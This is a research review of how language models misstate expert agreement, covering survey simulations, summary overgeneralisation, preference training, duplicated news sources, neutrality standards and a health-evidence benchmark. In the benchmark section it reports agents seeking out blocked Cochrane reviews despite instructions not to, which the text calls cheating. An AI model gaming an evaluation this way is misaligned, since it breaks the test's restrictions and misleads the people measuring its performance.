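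GPT-6-sol simulated Koreans' answers to eight survey questions. It identified the majority position on five and overstated that majority each time, by 21 to 45 percentage points. On the other three, it put the majority on the wrong side. Giving the simulated respondents detailed life stories made them no more accurate than giving them only an age, sex, education and region. The simulation was also no better than chance at predicting which of two groups favoured a position more. It matched the survey in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed the order of the groups in 51.

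Jang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which tends to make similar simulated people give identical answers, but the average error was the same at a temperature of 1. The other five models they tested had similar errors. They did not ask GPT-6-sol directly what share of Koreans held each view, so their results don't show how accurate its direct estimates would have been. In Gong and colleagues' test, direct estimates were usually more accurate than simulated answers.

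### Lost disagreement among finance chiefs

A simulation can also get the average right and lose most of the disagreement around it. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) measured this loss using a quarterly survey in which chief financial officers (CFOs) at American public companies rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 responses between 2002 and 2025, GPT-5.4 answered as the same executive on the same date. The individual answers have never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

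The average scores were fairly close, at 60.1 for the real CFOs and 56.6 for the simulated ones. To compare how much the CFOs in each group disagreed, Graham and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the simulated scores in each quarter by that of the real scores. The ratio is 1 if the simulated CFOs disagreed as much as the real ones, and 0 if the simulated CFOs all gave the same score.

The ratio averaged 0.75 overall. It was 0.90 for executives whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 0.26 for those answering for the first time.

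Suppose that the real and simulated scores both follow a normal distribution around 60, and that the real scores have a standard deviation of 16.5, the average in the survey. With a ratio of 0.26, the simulated scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.3. About 27% of the real CFOs would then give a pessimistic score, below 50, but only about 1% of the simulated CFOs would.

The prompt included up to 12 of each executive's previous scores, which already contained much of the spread, so the higher ratio does not show that the model had learned how much CFOs disagree. The ratios of 0.26 and 0.90 also describe different executives, but a further test suggests that the previous scores mattered. When Graham and colleagues removed them from the prompts for the same set of responses, the share of the variation in real scores that the model could explain fell from 38% to 10%. Company details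 and web search made up for little of the loss.

A survey of CFOs is closer to an expert survey than to a poll of the public, so the narrowing may also matter for accounts of expert opinion. Graham and colleagues say that Hansen and colleagues' simulation of professional economic forecasters had the same problem. They say the individual simulated forecasts were visibly more concentrated than the real ones in most quarters, although Hansen and colleagues had described the distributions as similar.

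## Why do models make these errors?

Models err in both directions. GPT-6-sol's simulated Koreans agreed with each other too much, while chatbots in the health audit gave unproven cancer therapies too much credibility. At least five processes could cause such errors, starting with the text a model is trained on and ending with the text it reads just before answering. Researchers have tested most of these processes, but usually by measuring something other than how models describe expert opinion.

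### Text is not a poll

Language models learn from text, but how often people write something is a poor guide to how many people believe it. Writers tend to leave out what readers already know, which researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of grass, which web pages may rarely describe as green because everyone knows it is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that in large collections of text, writers mention colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

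Experts often leave unstated what their field already accepts, which is probably why most of the climate abstracts that Cook and colleagues counted took no position on human-caused warming. Dissenters have more reason to speak up, and their papers can attract more attention. Efstratiou and colleagues found that papers at odds with official COVID-19 guidance were 69% more likely to attract more mentions on Twitter than papers consistent with it. A model that weighted views by how often they appear in text would therefore tend towards false balance on settled questions. Where a popular claim is widely repeated and the doubts appear only in specialist journals, the same model would tend towards false consensus.

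There is experimental evidence that repetition in training text can change a model's answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took four small Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on statements about 52 simple facts, varying the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% this rose to between 27% and 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the 50% condition as well, but the detailed results don't support this.)

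The share of unclear answers hardly rose. The models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one, which suggests that a model trained on conflicting claims may adopt one and never mention the conflict. That could lead to false consensus. But the questions were about facts such as the capital of France, and Churina and colleagues never asked the models how many people believed each answer.

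Other evidence suggests that models don't just repeat whatever is stated most often in text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked large models such as GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Expert opinion may be harder to get right than colours. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), impossible events hardly appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. Unlikely events do appear, which makes them harder to tell from likely ones. A rejected scientific claim is more like an unlikely event, because few experts hold it but plenty of people write about it.

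Cheon's three small models showed almost no false balance on climate change, even though many abstracts state no position and sceptics are vocal. Perhaps people have repeated the 97% figure so often that the consensus is now common in training text too. A better test would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could count how often the text supports and opposes each proposition in an expert survey, then check whether the model's answers are closer to those counts or to the survey. If the answers matched the survey even where the counts differed from it, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that these errors come from how often each view appears in the training text.

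### Summaries that drop qualifiers

Models can drop the limits on a finding even when they are summarizing an accurate source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Most were based on a set of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

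Researchers looked for three ways that language models broaden a conclusion: describing a specific or quantified group in general terms, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

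Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for the models' summaries as for the original abstracts. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals, while those from GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not. The table shows results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
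|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the whole study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they haven't tested this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad sentence. One such sentence was enough to count against a summary, and the analysis did not control for length.

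One hundred medical articles also had summaries written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. The claim that chatbots overgeneralise nearly five times as often as people comes from reading this odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 76% of the models' would have, which is less than twice as many. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a text doesn't have to broaden its claims.

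All of this concerns overstated findings, not overstated agreement. "Dulaglutide is effective" doesn't indicate how many diabetes specialists think so. The same tendency could still distort accounts of expert opinion, because the most common change was replacing a quantified claim with a generic one. In the bus survey, that would turn "58% of the economists surveyed agreed" into "economists agree", which is false consensus. It would also turn "a few economists disagree" into "economists disagree", which is closer to false balance.

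A simple test would be to give models reports of expert surveys to summarise, and count how often the summaries keep the percentages and the uncertain group. If they usually did, dropped qualifiers would be a poor explanation for errors about expert opinion. The explanation already looks weaker for Claude than for the other models. It also can't explain errors that a model makes when it has no document to summarise, unless the model learned to drop qualifiers in training.

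In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned to overgeneralize because scientists do it too, for example when they extend conclusions from Western samples to all people. Another possibility is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable.

### Training on human preferences

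After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. This could cause either error. If people prefer confident answers, models may learn to leave out dissent. If they prefer caution on sensitive subjects, models may learn to present two sides even when experts overwhelmingly favour one. And if they prefer answers that agree with them, models may learn to describe expert opinion as closer to the user's view than it is.

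*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this further training, using 84 unfinished sentences. Given "Abortion access in America should be", the earlier version completed the sentence with "a right, not a privilege". The trained version called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and neutrally summarized the main arguments. Given "Medicare for All would", the earlier version predicted a disaster, and the trained version described the proposal.

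Tam also looked at the models' internal activity. Previous work on the trained version had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in this activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. When Tam scored the 84 sentences along this direction, the scores had a range of 1.75 in the earlier version and only 0.40 in the trained one. Adding activity associated with progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden made the earlier version's text partisan, but the trained version's text stayed balanced.

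In the earlier work, though, pushing the trained version along the whole partisan direction did make it produce partisan text. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's normal output without removing it, so the neutrality is superficial and could fail, for instance if the model inferred a user's politics during a conversation.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When the researchers added the same push to both versions, internal scores shifted equally. Tam takes this as a sign that the structure survived training, but the size of the shift depends only on the push, so it would have been the same whatever training had done. The results also come from one small model. Its training combined example answers with preference data, so the results can't show which of the two produced the balance.

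Balance on abortion isn't false balance, since abortion policy depends on values. But a habit of balance learned on political questions might carry over to scientific questions that have become political. Cheon's results count against this for climate change, because the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, was among those that showed almost no false balance. Tam included scientific sentences, such as one about evolution, but did not compare the answers with what experts think.

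The evidence that this training narrows a model's answers is also indirect. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less when they came from assistants than from the assistants' base models, and models almost never chose "strongly agree" in the economists' test. A model that always gave the majority's answer would make a profession look united. In the UNESCO and UCL test, models abandoned many correct answers under pressure to agree with the user, but the test did not compare different kinds of training.

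If a base model made the same errors as the assistant built from it, preference training could not be the main cause. A stronger experiment would be to train copies of one model on ratings from people with different preferences, some favoring balanced answers and others confident ones, and score each copy's account of expert opinion against a survey of experts.

### Many pages, one source

A chatbot with web search may find ten pages that make the same claim, all copied from one press release. Suppose the claim starts out 50% likely to be true and a report is right 65% of the time. One supporting report makes the claim 65% likely, and three independent ones make it about 86% likely. Three copies of one report should leave it at 65%, so a model that counted them separately would be far too confident.

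News outlets often publish near-copies of the same article. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) checked a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Usually, the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or had licensed the same article. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

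| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The rise from one report to three copies was statistically significant only for the two smaller models, and the label also had little effect on them. With ten copies, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. The number of outlets also mattered, since Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

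Gemini 2.5 Pro handled labelled copies well but had more trouble with rewritten ones. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, and 36% of claims when a note labelled the three versions as rewrites of one story. Web pages rarely come with such a note, and outlets often rewrite the stories they reuse.

The models had learned nothing about these invented people, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates as false ones. On facts the models had learned, three copies raised acceptance of false claims much less, from 6% or 7% to between 16% and 31% for the three models with reported figures. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which models given conflicting text mostly rely on it for obscure subjects but tend to rely on what they learned in training for well-known ones. Repeated sources are therefore more likely to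 make a model misreport what transport economists think of free buses than whether climate scientists accept human-caused warming.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products. The models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, but repeating a statement from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Most of the models seldom chose "can't be answered", although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. A model that handles conflicting experts the same way would report one side's view as the answer.

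Newer models may not need warnings about copied reports, at least when they are told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models reports from two sources, along with the figures needed to calculate the exact probability that a claim was true, then told them to count each source only once. When reports from the same source had independent errors, this instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate. The size of the loss implies that their original answers were almost exactly right. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more accurate, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 only when the reports were nearly copies.

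Counting papers that share a dataset as one source can be a mistake. Five papers that analyse the same traffic data in different ways provide less evidence than five independent studies, but more than a single paper. A model that treated them as one paper would understate the support for their conclusion.

Reprints of the majority view push a model towards false consensus, while reprints of a fringe view push it towards false balance. Researchers could test this on expert opinion by giving a model the bus survey and between one and ten reprints of an article by a dissenting economist, then asking what economists think. If the answer stayed the same as reprints were added, repeated sources would not explain the error, at least when a survey is available.

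### Claims placed in a model's input

Users, documents and web pages can all bring claims about expert support into a conversation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that text placed in a model's input can change the consensus the model attributes to a group. The group in that case was members of the British public, but a model could make the same mistake about experts.

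Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a possible mechanism. They gave 12 models proposed answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science, and found that naming a source for an answer changed how much weight the models gave it, even though nothing confirmed that the answer came from that source. Models were also more easily persuaded by answers they already considered likely. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still went on to use it 93% to 100% of the time. A model might therefore be able to recognise a false claim about expert support and still repeat it.

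This explanation predicts that a model will err in the direction of the claim in its input. It can't explain errors on plain questions where the input contains no such claim, and many of the tests in economics and climate science use questions of that kind.

### Can one model make both errors?

The same model can err in both directions on closely related tasks. GPT-4 did so with the IPCC's confidence labels, and GPT-4o mini did so with the opinions of groups of Americans. But neither of the studies that found these errors scored a model's written accounts of expert opinion for both false consensus and false balance.

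If preference training rewards balance on political subjects and confidence elsewhere, a model should show false balance on settled questions that have become political, such as vaccine safety. The same model should show false consensus on open questions that few people outside the field argue about. A test that covered only one kind of question would make the model look biased in only one direction. Training it to hedge more would reduce false consensus but increase false balance.

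The table separates what researchers have tested from what they or others have inferred.

| Possible cause | What researchers tested | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of text | Repeating false statements in training changes answers to simple questions | Volume also affects accounts of expert opinion |
| Dropped qualifiers | Many models broaden findings when they summarise research | They also drop the shares of experts who agree or disagree |
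| Preference training | One small model became more balanced on politics after training that included preference data | Preferences caused the change, and it affects settled science |
| Repeated sources | Extra copies make some models accept more false claims | Copies also inflate the number of experts a model thinks agree |
| Claims in the input | Added text can change the consensus a model attributes to the public | The same happens with experts |

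These causes can also work together. A press release might overstate how many economists support free buses, and dozens of sites might copy it. A chatbot could then find the copies, drop the remaining qualifiers and give the confident answer that its training favoured. Researchers could detect the error by checking the answer against a survey of economists, but they would have to change one step at a time to find out which contributed most to the error.

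## How should a model report expert agreement?

A model that has the bus survey can report its figures. Published rules on balance tend to ask for neutrality instead, which can mean giving each view space in proportion to its support, giving every side equal space, or winning approval from people who disagree. These rules lead to very different answers when nearly all experts agree.

### Proportional space or equal space

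Wikipedia's rule of due weight covers both false consensus and false balance. Under the encyclopedia's neutrality policy, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) paraphrases it, an article should present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe views, which guards against false balance. It should also avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts, which guards against false consensus.

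Under this rule, an article on free buses would give most of its space to the view that they cut traffic and some to the doubts. But a reader couldn't tell from the space alone whether 58% or 80% of economists held the main view.

People and models can also apply the same rule very differently. Vlahos and colleagues gave four models their paraphrase of Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated part of the test, 86% of the ratings didn't change. The models may already have learned the policy in training, but writing it out clearly didn't make them apply the same standard. All four, including Grok, still rated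 Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

Proposals for chatbots often start from politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a model can only approximate neutrality, and describe four ways to do so in a single answer. The model can refuse to answer, give related facts without answering, present all reasonable views, or answer and label its own bias. They warn that presenting several views can lead to false balance. Including only reasonable views is meant to prevent this, but they acknowledge that people disagree about which views qualify. For a factual question, a survey of experts can at least show how much support each view has among specialists.

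*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral", and that AI companies have responded by using neutrality tests to tune their models. The paper criticises the tests that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have described because they measure only liberal or conservative slant and don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias".

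A test for political slant could easily miss false balance. A reply that gave equal space to a vaccine myth and the evidence against it might favour neither party but would still mislead readers about what doctors think.

### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a neutral answer gets as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue, and about the same amount from each. They tested it on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some heated, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length.

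The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who each rated one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced answers averaged 0.68 from people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from people on the more liberal side. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 and 0.72 from the same two groups. People gave the highest ratings, about 0.75, to answers that argued only for their own side, but the gap between these and the balanced answers was smaller than one might expect.

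Participants also wrote what they liked or disliked. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the comments on answers they had rated very poorly. An answer could receive several complaints.

| | Ordinary answers | Answers for one side | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated very poorly | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Of those, called one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Of those, accused of false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

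Complaints about one-sidedness were far more common than complaints about false balance, even for balanced answers. Multiplying the rows gives a fairer comparison between types of answer. About 0.4% of ratings of balanced answers, probably only about 15 comments, included a complaint of false balance. The rate for ordinary answers was almost the same.

These complaints are a poor measure of what the answers contained. Nearly half of the comments on poorly rated balanced answers called them one-sided, although each side had equal space. Some comments sorted as complaints of false balance were about answers that argued for only one side. The model that sorted the comments may have made mistakes, since it didn't see the answers. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". School vouchers are partly a question of values, so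 the complaint doesn't show that the answer misrepresented evidence.

People on both sides of an issue can approve of an answer without knowing whether it is true, so their approval doesn't show that it is accurate. Suppose supporters and opponents of free buses both read that economists are evenly split. Opponents may be glad to have so many economists on their side, and supporters may find the answer fair. Both groups could rate it higher than an answer that gives the survey's real figures, which opponents might dislike.

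Asking people whether an answer is fair doesn't solve this. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. These ratings rose and fell with approval, so participants who rated the summary highly may have been expressing general approval more than checking its contents.

The researchers chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They accept that people can approve of an answer that isn't true, but expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy. They leave that for future research. Their standard also calls for including a position when enough of the public holds it. That suits a policy debate, but an account of what climate scientists think has to be based on how many climate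 scientists hold each view.

### A check built from editors' judgments

An alternative is to ask experienced editors what makes an answer misleading and turn their reasoning into a test. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI answers about news and politics. Their company, Forum AI, interviewed senior people from fields such as journalism, intelligence and law about real answers, then wrote standards that other experts and an automated judge could apply.

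The standards depend on the kind of question. If the user asks for an argument for one side, writing it is neutral and refusing is a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it without overcorrecting. If the question is about what "should" happen, the answer has to be balanced and not steer the user. An answer that calls an issue nuanced has to show real complexity, not use "it's complicated" to hide a one-sided reply. The standards also address false balance in the form of treating claims with weak evidence as equivalent to claims with strong evidence.

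Rules like these would probably have suited the health audit's question about raw milk better than a general instruction to be balanced.

To test the standards, two experts separately judged whether about 160 answers were neutral. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of real cases it found.

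The 0.86 score is for a single verdict, neutral or not. Goldfarb and colleagues don't report a separate score for false equivalence, so the judge could be good at detecting partisan language and still miss most cases of false balance. To check, they could have experts label false equivalence separately, then test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in how much credibility they give a rejected claim.

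The company also argues that models can't make these judgments well without expert guidance. Its guided judge was far better at identifying poor sources than two AI agents that had to invent their own standards. But the agents had to guess what the experts counted as a poor source, and the comparison didn't cover neutrality. Forum AI also designed the standards, built the judge and ran the tests, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

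Another weakness is that the judge learned from labels that did not record disagreement among the experts. When the experts disagreed about an answer, a senior expert chose the final label, and a larger group could settle the hardest cases by majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and plan to keep a record of ambiguous cases.

### Does search help?

Search could supply figures that a model doesn't remember, but the model still has to find a good source and report it properly. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SciConBench, a set of 9,214 health questions based on Cochrane reviews. Cochrane reviewers gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and state what the evidence shows.

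For the main test, the researchers used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. Each model wrote a one-paragraph conclusion, which an automated system split into single facts and compared with the review. The score combines accuracy and coverage:

accuracy = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

coverage = share of the review's key facts that the answer includes

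score = 2 × accuracy × coverage ÷ (accuracy + coverage)

If an answer contained ten facts, of which the review supported six and contradicted one, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also included half of the review's key facts, its overall score would be about 0.52. The other three facts, which the review neither supported nor contradicted, would lower the score even if they were true, so a low score doesn't always mean the answer is false.

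Because a model with web access could find the Cochrane review, the researchers also ran the test with a filter that blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review.

| System | No search | Search | Search with reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

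Search clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely helped GPT-5.1 and made Gemini 3 Pro slightly worse. With the Cochrane reviews blocked, Claude's gain almost disappeared, and the other two did worse than with no search. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked. In Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the lead researcher describes agents looking for the reviews despite instructions in the prompt not to.

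That is cheating in a test, but a user who asks what the evidence shows is better served by a careful review than by a model's own reading of 20 studies. Models also did much better on the IPCC test once they could look up the labels.

Finding the right source wasn't enough, though. Jung and colleagues also tested three products with no filter. The share of conclusions containing at least one fact that contradicted the review was 56.3% for Google AI Overview, 59.0% for Google AI Mode and 50.8% for OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. A single contradiction was enough to count, so these figures don't mean that half of the conclusions were wrong overall. The researchers examined 20 records of agents at work and found errors in how the agents combined evidence in 18 of them. For example, agents overstated evidence that was "very uncertain" or invented the size of an effect.

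The benchmark measures claims about evidence, not about how many doctors agree. But a model that reports "very uncertain" evidence as a firm finding could easily report a divided survey as a consensus, so a search tool should keep the source's wording and figures wherever it can.

Counting papers is a poor substitute for a survey of experts. The search tool Consensus has a "Consensus Meter" that shows how many papers answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* reports an informal test of the tool in September 2025. When asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, Consensus wrote that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but its meter leaned towards "yes".

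The free version summarises at most ten papers, so one paper can move the meter by ten percentage points. The meter also appears to give a weak study the same weight as a strong one. Few researchers publish papers to refute treatments they consider implausible, and according to the McGill article, much of the criticism of pseudoscience appears in blogs, podcasts and magazines that Consensus doesn't search. The meter could therefore show wide support for a treatment that most specialists reject.

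The wording of the question also affected the answer. Consensus gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, but when asked about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and stressed the lack of good evidence. Repeating a question could also change the answer. On whether acetaminophen in pregnancy leads to low birth weight, Consensus twice wrote that "some studies" had found no increased risk, and once attributed this finding to large studies and systematic reviews, which makes the evidence sound stronger.

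One person's trial can't show how often this happens, and the tool may have changed since then. But the trial does suggest that a model asked about expert opinion should search for surveys, official assessments and systematic reviews by name before counting papers.

### Does telling a model to be accurate help?

How a model should report expert agreement depends on what it was doing wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In one experiment, they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

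Arguments for the theory raised people's belief in it by 11.9 points out of 100 without that instruction, but by only 4.6 points with it. Arguments against the theory stayed about as effective, lowering belief by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 with it. Among the model's claims for the theory, the share that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9% with the instruction.

Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it made no real attempt and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did promote the theory, its arguments were less persuasive than before.

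People still came to believe the theories slightly more, largely because of true statements. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context. False balance can work the same way. A reply might accurately quote three economists who doubt that free buses cut traffic, but not mention that they belong to the 18%.

The experiments also suggest that readers' objections to misleading arguments may offer some protection, but not reliably. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated the side arguing against the theories more highly.

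In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of research summaries, by contrast, asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. The two results are compatible. Costello and colleagues had told their model to promote a theory that was usually false, so an instruction to be truthful discouraged false claims. The summarising models had no instruction to mislead, and a model may not treat an overly broad conclusion as inaccurate.

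An instruction that names the likely error may work better than a general request for accuracy. For expert opinion, the instruction could be to keep the percentages, the experts who were uncertain and the exact question. Neither group of researchers tested such an instruction, but researchers could easily compare it with "be accurate" by asking models to summarise real expert surveys.

### Rewriting a faulty answer

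Suppose the bus survey took place in March 2026, and the economists who disagreed mostly gave the same reason. A user asks what economists think about free buses and traffic, and a model replies:

> Economists are divided on free buses. Some argue that free buses cut traffic by getting drivers out of their cars, while others say most new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled.

A better answer would be:

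> In a March 2026 survey of 500 transport economists, 58% agreed that making city buses free reduces car traffic, 24% were uncertain and 18% disagreed. The main objection was that many new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled. The survey didn't cover whether cities should pay for free buses.

The rewritten answer gives the group, the date, the exact claim and all three shares. The user also learns why some economists disagree, without concluding that they make up half the profession.

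A model should take more care in describing dissent when nearly all experts agree, because showing Koehler's readers percentages alone did not fully offset the effect of opposing comments. An answer about the cause of global warming should give the level of agreement and a short weight-of-evidence statement before any dissent, and say how few climate scientists share the dissenting view. If the user didn't ask about dissent, the answer may not need to describe the dissenting argument.

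When no survey exists, the model shouldn't invent a percentage or fall back on "economists are divided". It could write:

> I don't know of a survey that asked economists whether free buses reduce car traffic, so I can't say how many hold each view. The effect depends largely on whether the new passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or cycled.

"I don't know of a survey" is safer than "there is no survey", since the model may have missed one. The second sentence explains the main point in dispute without sorting economists into "some" and "others", which a reader could take for equal camps. If the model finds a survey on a related question, such as whether cheaper fares reduce traffic, it can report the result as long as it states the question the economists answered. If it finds a good review of the evidence, it can report the review's conclusion, but shouldn't present it as a count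 of economists.

### Is this too long, too precise or too deferential?

The rewritten answer is longer than the faulty one (50 words against 32), and users seem to care about length. In the neutrality study, people who liked an answer praised its clarity and conciseness less often when it was balanced (72%) than when it was a model's ordinary answer (82%). The first sentence of the rewritten answer gives the group, date, question and shares in 25 words. In a casual conversation, a model could stop there and add the dissent if the user asks. It doesn't need to cite a survey for a question on which nobody seriously disagrees, such as whether the Earth is round.

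A figure such as 58% can also look more exact than it is, especially if few experts replied. The model can write "about six in ten of those who replied", or give the response rate when it is very low. For a panel of 20 people, "11 of 20" is better than "55%" because readers can see how few people answered. Replacing the number with "most" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it, and readers would still form their own estimate.

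The objection about deference is harder to answer, because experts can be wrong and opening with the percentage who agree may discourage people from thinking further. But consensus messages have only a small effect on people's own beliefs, which suggests that this risk is minor. A model can also report what experts think without endorsing it. If new traffic data contradicted the view of most economists, a good answer would give the survey result and then the conflicting data.

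If the user asks whether their city should make buses free, the model should not defer to the experts. The answer also depends on what else the city could do with the money and how much its residents value cheaper travel, so the model should report the 58% as evidence about traffic and leave the choice to the user.
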